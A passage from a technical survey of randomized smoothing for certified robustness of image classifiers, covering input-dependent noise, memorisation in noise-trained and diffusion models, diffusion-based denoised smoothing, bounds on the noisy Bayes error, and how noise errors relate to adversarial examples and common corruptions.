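|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 23 billion | 22 | 37 |
| 0.12 | 27 | 1,030 billion | 11 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 3,190 billion | 7.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion | 4.8 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 132 billion | not reported | not reported |

Noise training makes both networks much less steep where the paper measured them. But the estimates come from searching for steep places near each image, and a search can miss the steepest one. The paper therefore presents its improved CIFAR-10 results as an approximation that helps explain why attacks succeed less often than the certificates would lead one to expect, not as a guarantee. That experiment also favours the method by training the network with noise of 0.5 but using noise of 0.12 for the vote. Using the upper bound of 6 for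 LiResNet would give a guarantee, with small radii about 8% larger at σ = 0.12 and less than 1% larger at σ = 0.5.

The paper's other improvement needs no estimate of L. Using the full radius formula safely requires a bound on every rival class's vote share, and dividing the permitted 0.1% risk of error among 1,000 ImageNet classes makes each bound loose. The paper merges the rarely chosen classes into one group, so only three to five bounds are needed. On ImageNet, this kept most of the short formula's advantage at small radii and most of the full formula's advantage at large radii, without extra network queries.

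### Letting the noise level vary

One noise level may not suit all the data, as the earlier example with two distant groups of inputs showed. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) choose a level for each input by starting from a common value and adjusting it step by step to increase the estimated radius. This raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet, without retraining any network. When they also varied the noise in training, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 reached 68.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on ImageNet.

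However, the smoothing theorem does not cover this procedure, because it assumes that σ stays fixed when the image changes. If the attacked image gets its own noise level, its answer can differ from the original image's even inside the claimed radius.

Alfarra and colleagues fix this by adding a memory that stores each classified input with its prediction and certified region. A later input that falls inside a stored region receives that region's prediction. If a new region would overlap a stored one with a different prediction, the system trims the new region. In their experiments, regions with different predictions never overlapped, so the memory never changed a result.

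The repaired guarantee holds mainly because the memory enforces it. The system could claim twice the radius around every image and guarantee it the same way, as long as it trimmed the overlaps. If an attacked image arrives before the original, the memory contains nothing that could correct a wrong answer, and the system will later use that memory to give the original the same wrong answer. The reported figures are therefore not equivalent to certified accuracies at a fixed noise level.

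A certificate without a memory has to allow for the change in σ between neighbouring inputs. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that in high dimensions the relative change in σ per unit of distance must be very small, because even a slight change in σ produces noise vectors of almost entirely different lengths. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, nearly all noise vectors have lengths within about 1 of 27.7. Raising σ by only 5% moves the typical length to 29.1, so the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap. A base classifier could give one answer on the first set and another on the second, and the certificate has to cover that case.

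If σ could change by 1% per unit of distance, the largest noise level could be at most about 1.7 times the smallest, because no two possible CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart. The two groups in the earlier example needed levels that differed by a factor of almost four. The same paper concludes that input-dependent noise has limited potential to improve on a constant level, and that some earlier claims for it are invalid. The paper's certificates work on small and medium-sized problems, but numerical instability still prevents their use on ImageNet.

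## How close do trained models come to the ideal?

The noisy Bayes classifier minimises the log loss when the training data are unlimited. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network that exactly minimised the loss on those images would be a much worse classifier. Networks do well partly because training stops short of that minimum.

### The exact minimum on a finite training set

Noise-augmented training draws fresh noise at every step but keeps returning to the same n images. Its loss therefore approaches the expected loss on a distribution made of n equal Gaussian clouds, one around each training image. Chapelle and colleagues named this objective the vicinal risk in 2000, because it averages the loss over the vicinity of each example. The formula for the noisy posterior applies to this distribution too, so the exact minimiser gives class k the probability

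Σ w_i(z) over the training images i in class k, where w_i(z) = exp(−|z − x_i|²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−|z − x_j|²/2σ²).

A Gaussian-kernel classifier gives each training image a weight that decreases with its distance from the noisy input z, then picks the label with the largest total weight. Gao and colleagues used this rule to study which labellings are preserved under the noise.

With thousands of pixels, one training image usually gets nearly all the weight. If the squared distances from z to two training images differ by 10, then at σ = 0.5 the farther image gets e⁻²⁰ times the weight of the nearer one, or about two billionths. The noise alone produces gaps of that size. If a test image is equally far from two training images that are a distance of 10 apart, adding noise at σ = 0.5 makes its squared distances to them differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The exact minimiser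 is therefore almost the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image.

This rule is nearly perfect on noisy copies of the training images. If all 50,000 images were at least 5 apart, a noisy copy at σ = 0.5 would be closer to its original than to any other training image at least 98% of the time. The rule does badly on new photographs because distance between raw pixels depends heavily on background and position. For example, photographs of two frogs on different leaves can be farther apart than photographs of a frog and a toad on the same leaf.

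Real networks are far from this minimum. When Sun and colleagues discarded hard images partway through training at σ = 0.5, the network classified fewer than about half of the noisy copies correctly for 20% of the training images. The kernel classifier would have got nearly all of these images right.

With enough data, the kernel classifier would approach the noisy Bayes classifier, but the amount needed is impractically large. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that for the corresponding denoising problem, the number of examples has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

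### Noise as a penalty on steep slopes

An older account of noise training explains why it should favour smooth classifiers. Bishop showed in 1995 that training with a little noise is approximately the same as training on clean data with a penalty on steep outputs. For two classes and the log loss, let g(x) be the network's log-odds, p its probability for class 1 and y the label, 0 or 1. Expanding the loss around a clean input, the first-order effect of the noise averages to zero, and the second-order effect is

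(σ²/2) · [ p(1 − p)|∇g|² + (p − y)∇²g ],

where ∇²g is the sum of the second derivatives of g. Where p equals the true probability of class 1, the term with (p − y) averages to zero over the labels. The rest is a penalty on the squared slope, heaviest where the network is undecided.

This expansion is valid only if the network's output is nearly quadratic over the range of the noise, and at the levels used for smoothing it can be badly wrong. For the earlier ripple in the log-odds, with a height of 0.1 and a period of 0.06, the formula gives an average penalty of about 0.43 at σ = 0.25 and p near one half, which would be more than enough to remove the ripple. But the noise spans many periods, and the ripple actually raises the expected loss by only about 0.0006. The formula therefore greatly overstates how strongly training suppresses such fine irregularities.

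The exact minimiser can also change sharply. At σ = 0.5, the formula for the gradient of the log-odds gives a change of 40 per unit of distance halfway between two training images of different classes that are 10 apart. The probability of a class can therefore fall from 99% to 1% over a distance of 0.23.

### Why training stops short of memorising

Researchers have compared trained models with the ideal most closely in diffusion models. A denoiser trained to minimise the squared error on n images has an exact solution, Σ w_i(z) x_i, with the same weights as the kernel classifier. Its output is usually the nearest training image, so an image generator built from it could only reproduce its training set. Real generators produce new images, so they must have learned something else. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) attributes their success to not minimising the training loss perfectly.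 It shows that on CIFAR-10 the losses on training and held-out images fall together at first, then separate when the model starts to copy.

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, compared the exact solution for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on the same images and one trained on all 50,000. They counted a generated image as memorised if it was more than three times closer to one training image than to any other. The network trained on 1,000 images memorised 92% of the images it generated, compared with none for the network trained on 50,000.

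They also tested each denoiser on noisy test images, one noise level at a time. At low noise, the exact solution returned memorised images almost every time. The network trained on the same 1,000 images hardly ever did so at low noise, and its rate peaked at 26% at medium noise. Swapping the two networks only at medium noise levels was enough to switch memorisation on or off in the generated images. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as is usual for this type of model, the medium range was about 0.07 to 4.2 on the scale used for smoothing, which includes the usual smoothing levels of 0.25 to 1.0.

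Dodson and colleagues attribute the low-noise result to a lack of training examples near noisy test images. Suppose the training image closest to a CIFAR-10 test image is 7 away. At σ = 0.25, noisy copies of the training image lie about 13.9 from the original training image, give or take 0.2, while noisy copies of the test image lie about 15.5 from it. The training loss doesn't constrain the network at 15.5, so the network has to extrapolate. At σ = 1.0, the two distances are 55.4 and 55.9, and the noise lengths vary by 0.7, so the two sets overlap.

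Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long memorisation takes by training networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. The networks generated good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of pictures. Copying began only after about 300 steps per picture, so with 32,768 pictures it would take nearly 10 million steps. Larger networks reached both stages sooner. The delay before copying also grew with the number of pictures when every step used the whole training set, so repetition of the same pictures does not explain it. Bonnaire and colleagues favour the explanation that networks learn broad, smooth patterns before fine ones. The smooth part of the exact solution is close to the ideal for unlimited data, while the fine part depends on the particular training set.

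*Taking a Big Step* (2025) instead credits large learning rates, which prevent training from settling into a very narrow minimum. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026, *Beyond Sample Copying*) found that, in a two-dimensional model they could solve exactly, errors in the denoiser blurred the sharp pull towards individual training points. Dodson and colleagues report a dispute over whether the randomness of the training targets matters. These explanations can all be partly right, but none proves that a noise-trained classifier ends up near the noisy Bayes classifier. A classifier learns one label per image, which is much less information than the image itself, so the time it takes to memorise may also be quite different from a denoiser's.

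### What a generalisation bound can guarantee

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training set. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, prove one for a vote with noise on both the input and the network's weights. It belongs to a family known as PAC-Bayes bounds, which charge a classifier for the distance between its weights after training and a guess made before seeing the data. For m training examples and two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data is at most

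training error with a margin γ + 4√( (KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and the prior guess. The training error counts an example as wrong unless the correct class scores higher than every other class by the margin.

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term adds 7 percentage points even if KL is zero, and it exceeds 100% once KL passes about 3,100. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same spread as the weight noise. With this prior, a network with a million weights, each a tenth the size of that spread, would already have a KL of 5,000. The bound also requires that, at least half the time, the weight noise changes the network's scores by less than γ/8 for every possible input. This is hard to satisfy when the input noise has a length of 13.9.

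Jin and colleagues extend the bound to altered inputs, up to a radius that depends on how much each layer can stretch its input. The theorem's practical use is in designing a training penalty that limits this stretching, and they report better certified accuracy with it. A few hundred held-out images give a much tighter estimate for a finished network than the bound does. Neither method compares the network with the noisy Bayes classifier.

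### Labelling the average clean image

Another way to approximate the ideal is to remove the noise with a generative model before classifying. Salman and colleagues' denoised smoothing does this by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a published diffusion model. They choose the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, apply the model once, and pass the output to a published classifier. Neither network needs further training.

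A denoiser with the lowest squared error returns the average of the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy input z, weighted by their probability given z. The label of this average can differ from the most probable label. Suppose the clean input behind z was −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the labels of these inputs are A, B and A. The denoiser returns 0, so the classifier answers B, although A is the best answer and is right 80% of the time.

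These probabilities arise at z = 0 and σ = 1 if the inputs −1 and 1 each make up 43.4% of the data and 0 makes up 13.2%. The noisy Bayes classifier then outputs A everywhere. An ordinary classifier with boundaries at ±0.5, applied to the average, outputs B whenever z is between −0.69 and 0.69. The table also includes a method that randomly draws one clean input according to its probability given z, then labels it.

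| Method | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|
| Noisy Bayes classifier | 13% |
| Label one randomly drawn clean input | 22% |
| Label the average clean input | 35% |

Drawing several clean inputs and taking a vote lowers the error towards 13%. At z = 0, one draw gives A 80% of the time, and a majority of 11 draws gives A 99% of the time. DensePure, a method by Xiao and colleagues, does this with images by running a diffusion model several times from the same noisy copy and taking a vote over the classifier's labels for the results. Each noisy copy gets its own vote, before the smoothing vote over all the copies.

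The average can be better than a single draw. If z could have come only from −1 or 1, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the average is −0.4, which has the more probable label, while a single draw has the other label 30% of the time. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step, which gives roughly the average, than on images denoised through the full sequence of steps, which gives something like a single draw. Their explanation is that each further step adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original, so the details the denoiser fills in partly determine the classification.

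Averaging doesn't necessarily destroy information about the label. If z moves by a small step v, the average clean image moves by Cv/σ², where C is the covariance matrix of the clean images that could have produced z. This movement always has a positive component along v if the data vary in that direction, so two noisy inputs that differ in such a direction never have the same average. The error arises when a classifier treats the average as a clean image. A classifier trained on denoised images could, in principle, learn the noisy posterior. In the three-point example, it would learn to predict A everywhere.

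Training the classifier further on denoised images helps in practice. On CIFAR-10, it raised the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' method from 76.7% to 79.3% at radius 0.25, and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, chose the noise adversarially. They started from a random noise vector, took a step that made the denoised image harder to classify, and trained the classifier on the result. They compared three versions of the same 110-layer classifier behind the same diffusion model, using 500 test images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

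| Training of the classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Also on denoised images, random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Also on denoised images, adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Training with random noise brings the classifier closer to the noisy Bayes classifier. Training with adversarial noise changes the objective, as SmoothAdv does, and both methods improve results only at the larger radii.

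### Estimating the noisy posterior with a diffusion model

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, do without a separate classifier. (The first version of their paper was *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*.) They estimate the density of the noisy input z under each class and apply Bayes' rule, with all classes equally common. The diffusion model takes a class as an extra input. Let h_k(u) be its estimate of the average clean image of class k behind a noisy image u. The estimate of the density works like this:

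1. Add more noise to z, raising its noise level from σ to some higher level b. Call the result u.
2. Consider the image at a slightly lower level a, on the way from z to u. Given both z and u, its average is [(b² − a²)z + (a² − σ²)u] / (b² − σ²).
3. The class model sees only u, and puts that average at [(b² − a²)h_k(u) + a²u] / b².
4. Square the distance between the two averages, multiply it by a weight that the theory supplies, and add up the results over many noise levels.

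The negative of this sum, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the log density of z under class k. The method picks the class with the smallest sum, which is the class that best explains how to undo the extra noise. With a perfect diffusion model and very small steps between noise levels, the bound would be exact and the method would return the noisy posterior.

Chen and colleagues call this version the exact posterior classifier, but its answers are not exact. With the theoretical weights, it classified only 67.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at σ = 0.25. Ignoring all noise levels up to 1 raised its accuracy to 82.8%. An earlier classifier of the same kind for clean images was 44.5% accurate with the theoretical weights and 94.9% accurate with the weights used to train the diffusion model. A perfect model would do best with the theoretical weights, so these results suggest that the model's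 errors at low noise levels obscure the differences between classes.

The second version first denoises z, then measures how well each class model recovers that image from noisier versions of the input. This approximates an average of the log density over many noisy copies of the denoised image, and it needs only one extra pass through the network. With 100 noise levels, it certified 80.7% of images at radius 0.25 and 50.8% at 0.75, compared with 77.4% and 35.7% for the exact posterior version. With 1,000 levels, it certified 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75.

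Those results come from 512 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Every copy needs a pass through the network for each noise level and class. Chen and colleagues put the total at about a billion passes per image, but multiplying their figures (10,000 copies, 1,000 levels and 10 classes) gives 100 million. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 images a second with a diffusion model of similar size and a classifier. At that rate, 100 million passes would take 34 hours, while the 100,000 copies that Carlini and colleagues use take two minutes.

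Using the same noise for every class reduces the random error in the comparison, so far fewer levels give the same accuracy. For data sets with many classes, Chen and colleagues also drop badly fitting classes after a few levels. Certifying one 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet picture still took them about 100,000 seconds (28 hours) with only 1,000 noisy copies. At radius 0.5 they certified 38.3% of these pictures, compared with 31.5% for the best of the earlier methods they retrained at this size.

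The diffusion classifier also has a robustness guarantee that doesn't require a vote. Its class scores already average over noise, which limits how steeply they can change with the input. The guaranteed radius can never exceed 0.39, and the best average achieved was 0.156.

### Comparing the results

The table sets the published CIFAR-10 figures side by side, again as certified accuracy in per cent.

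| Method | Test images | Noisy copies | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no further training | 10,000 | 100,000 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Carlini and colleagues, further training | 10,000 | 100,000 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 512 | 10,000 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 500 | 10,000 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

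Each figure is based on about 500 images, so its margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.25 could therefore be due to chance, but their leads at 0.5 and 0.75 probably are not.

Certifying a given radius with fewer noisy copies requires a lower error rate. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, the classifier can misclassify at most 3 of 10,000 copies. With 100,000 copies, it can misclassify about 100, which is about three times the rate. Chen and colleagues certified more than half of their images under the stricter 10,000-copy limit.

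The methods also use different data. Carlini and colleagues' classifier was pretrained on a large collection of other photographs before it was trained on CIFAR-10, whereas Chen and colleagues' diffusion model used only CIFAR-10. When Chen and colleagues repeated Carlini and colleagues' method with their own diffusion model and another classifier, they got 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0% at the first three radii. The choice of diffusion model therefore seems to matter little. The classifier matters more, since Hedayatnia and colleagues' 110-layer network certified only 61.4% at radius 0.25 without further training.

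These papers don't always give the same figures for earlier work. Chen and colleagues list 73.8% at radius 0.25 for the method of Carlini and colleagues, who report 76.7%. At the same radius, Carlini and colleagues list 74.9% for the best SmoothAdv network, which had reached 81% with extra data. Diffusion models have barely improved on that 81%, but they have improved on the 63% that SmoothAdv reached at radius 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results so far at 0.75 and 1.0, but their comparison leaves out Chen and colleagues, whose results are level with theirs at 0.75 and well behind at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues also report 42.8% for ordinary further training at radius 1.0, much higher than the 35.5% that Carlini and colleagues got with a stronger classifier, so part of their lead may come from differences in set-up.

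Other recent work changes the smoothing procedure or replaces it. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) treat the steps of a diffusion model as a sequence of noisy observations of the input, each of which can depend on the previous ones. They use a rule from differential privacy to add up how much an attacker could gain from all the observations, and report higher certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. They report certification nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues for abandoning the vote where security is critical, because of the computation it requires and its small chance of a false certificate, and develops networks whose slopes are limited by design.

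### What the results say about β_σ

Any classifier's noisy error is an upper limit on β_σ, the noisy Bayes error. Papers on smoothing seldom report noisy error, but certified accuracies give a limit on it. At σ = 0.25, the classifier of Chen and colleagues gave the correct class at least 50% of the votes on 91.2% of images. It gave at least 84.1% of the votes on 82.2% of images, 97.7% on 70.7%, and 99.87% on 54.5%. The average share of correct votes is therefore at least

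0.5 × 91.2 + 0.341 × 82.2 + 0.136 × 70.7 + 0.021 × 54.5 = 84.4%.

The noisy Bayes classifier does at least as well, so β_σ for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 is at most about 16%, plus or minus 3 points because few images were tested. The same calculation gives 18% for Carlini and colleagues' model with further training, on the full test set, and 36% for Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results. Better models have more than halved this upper bound in five years, so much of the error that noise seemed to make unavoidable was due to shortcomings in the networks or in this rough calculation.

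There is no comparably informative lower limit on β_σ. The kernel classifier fits its own training set at least as well as the noisy Bayes classifier does, so its error on noisy training images, averaged over possible training sets, is a lower limit. But if the images are at least 5 apart, that error is below 2% even at σ = 0.5. The true value of β_σ could therefore lie almost anywhere below the upper limit, and Zhang and Sun's estimated ceiling on robust accuracy does not determine it.

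At σ = 0.5, the limit for CIFAR-10 is about 33%, based on the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues and assuming that they used this noise level for the network in their table. For full-sized ImageNet pictures, the limit is about 25%, based on their certified accuracies of 74%, 64% and 56% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. This second figure has a margin of 8 points because they tested only 100 images. ImageNet's limit is no higher than CIFAR-10's, even though it has a hundred times as many classes. A likely reason is that larger pictures are more redundant, so a network can average out more of the noise.

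## What does the ideal explain about robustness in practice, and what does it leave out?

The noisy Bayes classifier makes as few errors as possible on randomly noisy images, but attackers choose their alterations. Random noise and attacks are related because, if a classifier gets even a small share of an image's noisy copies wrong, many of the other copies lie very close to an error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that we should expect adversarial examples in networks that make mistakes under noise.

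### From errors under noise to errors nearby

Let μ be the share of an image's noisy copies that the base classifier gets wrong at noise level σ. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

which is positive because Φ⁻¹ is negative for shares below one half. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 5.54 from it at this noise level. Random noise of that length causes an error only once in a hundred tries, while a chosen alteration less than a twentieth as long is enough to reach one.

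The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result about the noisy copies for boundaries of any shape. Among all regions that contain a share μ of a Gaussian cloud, a half-space has the smallest part of the cloud within any given distance of it. So if a classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to any classifier, including the noisy Bayes classifier, on any image where it makes errors under noise.

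The inequality does not cover the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong beyond that. At σ = 0.1, a typical noise vector has length 5.54, and the lengths vary by only about 0.07. About 1% of the noisy copies are therefore errors, and a typical copy is 0.17 from the nearest error, while the clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error.

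If the base classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the smoothing theorem gives a certified radius of 0.23. This is a lower bound on how far an attacker must move the image to change the majority vote, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. The same number is an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, because a flat boundary is the best case for single queries.

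### How closely real networks follow the relation

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the error nearest to the clean image with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the loss. The networks had trained on clean images, on noisy images or, for CIFAR-10 only, on attacked images. For most test images, the noise level and the distance to the nearest error were close to the relation that holds for a flat boundary. The network trained on attacked images departed from this relation most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

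Single images can differ more from the flat-boundary prediction. On one CIFAR-10 image, a network got about 1.7% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.05, which would put a flat boundary 0.106 away, and the attack found an error at 0.12. On a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The predicted distance to that class was 0.246, and an attack aimed at it found an error at 0.189. But an attack that could aim at any class found an error at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, the network would get 38% of the noisy copies wrong.

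Ford and colleagues also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image at σ = 0.1. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the isoperimetric limit, so these networks could become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors under noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the link between robustness to noise and robustness to small adversarial changes. It resisted small changes to clean digits, but under noise of 0.3 it classified 78.2% of them correctly, compared with 96.9% for a network trained on clean digits. Such a network can learn to push every pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

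The ideal would avoid much of this vulnerability. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, one of the noise-trained networks classified 99.4% of noisy training images correctly but only 62.2% of noisy test images. Its test error of 38% is more than twice the upper limit of about 16% on β_σ implied by Chen and colleagues' results. Most of its errors under noise were therefore avoidable, and so were many of the nearby errors that came with them.

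### Noise training against attacks, without a vote

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested noise training with almost unlimited data. A program drew random curves as 60 × 60 pixel images, and a network classified each curve by whether it crossed itself. Because the program could compute the right label for any curve, they could give the network 66 million images without a repeat.

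It classified 98.75% of clean test images correctly, but only 12.86% after a PGD attack whose changes, with an ℓ2 norm of 0.15, are very hard to see. Training with noise at σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under attack to 92.84%, with one query per image. The remaining errors were mostly on curves that nearly crossed or only just crossed, which people also find hard.

Kindermans and Staats say the gain arises because the noise, which has a typical length of 4.8, brings the attacked images well inside the range of the training data. That is doubtful, because nearly all the noisy copies lie between about 4.6 and 5.0 from their originals, while an attacked image lies only 0.15 from its original. As with CIFAR-10, the network has to extrapolate inwards. It extrapolated well here, but a low loss under noise does not guarantee that it will.

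They expected noise training to help less on photographs, because there are fewer of them and their labels are less reliable. More pixels also made their own task harder. At 120 × 120 pixels, where an attack of the same strength per pixel has a norm of 0.30, the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under attack.

Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training improved it more on CIFAR-10, where they could compare the two. Unlike in the usual noise training, they drew a new noise level for each image, between 0 and a maximum such as 0.4. An ideal classifier can largely infer the noise level from the image, so on a nearly clean image it would behave like the Bayes classifier for very little noise. It would then have less need to ignore the small clues that attackers exploit.

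*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on seven image datasets, measuring both accuracy under attack and the probability of a correct answer under random changes. In most cases adversarial training did better on both measures, while methods that train on random changes kept more accuracy on clean images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. If the random changes in the test match those in training, no classifier can beat the ideal on the second measure, so a better score for adversarial training would mean that the noise-trained networks had fallen short of the ideal.

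The flat-boundary relation shows why noise training alone has difficulty with strong attacks. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. For an image to be safe from every change of that length, the network can misclassify at most about one in 4,000 of its noisy copies at σ = 0.5, and one in 600 billion at σ = 0.25. Errors that rare barely affect the average training loss, and random sampling seldom finds them, whereas adversarial training searches for them directly.

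*Fast* adversarial training uses a single attack step per image. The best such method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) classified 79.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, its accuracy was 42.4% at 8/255 and, when trained for the weaker attack, 76.1% at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that standard adversarial training reached 60.6% accuracy on clean images and 27.6% under AutoAttack.

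Better-chosen noise may narrow the difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers a training problem in which the distribution of the changes can also be chosen, and proves that the best distribution is not Gaussian and does not spread equally in all directions. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested a related idea on small pictures of clothing. They added noise inside the network, at training and test time, and shaped it to match how attacks changed the network's internal values. At an attack strength of 0.10, accuracy was 54% with the shaped noise and 26% with equal noise in every direction. The noise stayed on during the test, so these figures describe a randomised classifier. A PGD-style attack may do worse against such a classifier simply because the gradients are noisy.

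### Fog, blur and other corruptions

Cameras and weather alter images even when there is no attacker. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images damaged in many ways at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Corruption | Trained on clean images | Adversarially trained | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
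|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 75.4 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 51.8 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 41.5 |

Noise training helped most where the damage resembled noise. The results for blur were mixed. Training with noise up to 0.1 raised accuracy from 51% to 80% for frosted-glass blur but lowered it from 81% to 72% for motion blur. At the most severe loss of contrast, the clean-trained network classified 86% of images correctly, while the network trained with this noise classified 19% correctly.

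The ideal classifier can show a similar weakness. In the earlier example, the frog and toad images are 1 apart and the frog is nine times as common. At σ = 0.25, the noisy Bayes classifier puts its boundary 0.64 from the frog and classifies both images correctly. If uniform grey lies halfway between the two images, lowering the contrast moves each towards the middle. At a quarter of the original contrast, the toad is 0.625 from the original frog image, so the classifier misclassifies it as a frog. A boundary at 0.5 would still classify it correctly, but training with noise moved the boundary towards the rare class. It is unknown whether this accounts for much of the loss on real images.

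On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy over the corruptions that Ford and colleagues could test from 45.0% to 52.6%, but accuracy on fog and low contrast again fell. The benefit was also fragile. The noise-trained network was right on 57% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but on only 10% after JPEG compression of the same noisy images. Compression changed the noise in ways that people can hardly see, and the network had trained only on uncompressed noise.

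Preble and colleagues found the same dependence on the type of noise. Under strong motion blur, their network correctly classified 30% of images without added noise, 29% with equal noise in every direction and 64% with noise shaped by the effects of blur. But noise shaped by one kind of damage gave little or no protection against most others, so an engineer has to know roughly what damage to expect.

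### Large changes, shifted data and wrong labels

The smoothing certificate covers only small ℓ2 changes, and many realistic attacks are large in that norm. Turning a 5 × 5 patch of a colour image from black to white is a change of norm 8.7, while the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 1 is 3.8. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can be a larger change still. If a CIFAR-10 image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift changes every value and has a norm of 55.4, the largest possible, though the picture looks the same to a person.

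Other changes alter what the image shows, which may change the correct label. Kindermans and Staats could study such changes because their program generates each curve from a list of hidden numbers. They attacked those numbers instead of the pixels and recomputed the label each time. Even without noise training, the network classified 94.8% of images correctly under the most effective of these attacks. It handled changes to the curve far better than invisible changes to the pixels.

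The noisy Bayes classifier is also ideal only while the data distribution stays the same. Suppose the frog and toad images are equally common in training and σ = 0.5. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between them and errs on 16% of noisy inputs. If frogs later become nine times as common as toads, it still errs on 16%, while the Bayes classifier for the new mix would err on 7%. The certified radii do not change, so they cannot be used to detect the shift.

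Wrong labels matter less if they are evenly spread. If the same share of labels is wrong in both classes, and that share is below one half, the more probable class at each input stays the same, and so does the ideal classifier. Mistakes in only one class move the boundary. If people label 30% of the toads "frog" in the same example, with both images equally common, the classifier learns to predict "frog" wherever the true probability of a frog exceeds 29%. The boundary's distance from the toad falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The radii around both images are still valid for the new boundary, although the training labels put it in the wrong place.

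### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification does not yet amount to security. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class. If an attacker has already moved a frog image deep into the "toad" region, the altered image can have a large certified radius. The user then sees a certified "toad" label and cannot tell from the certificate that the image was altered.

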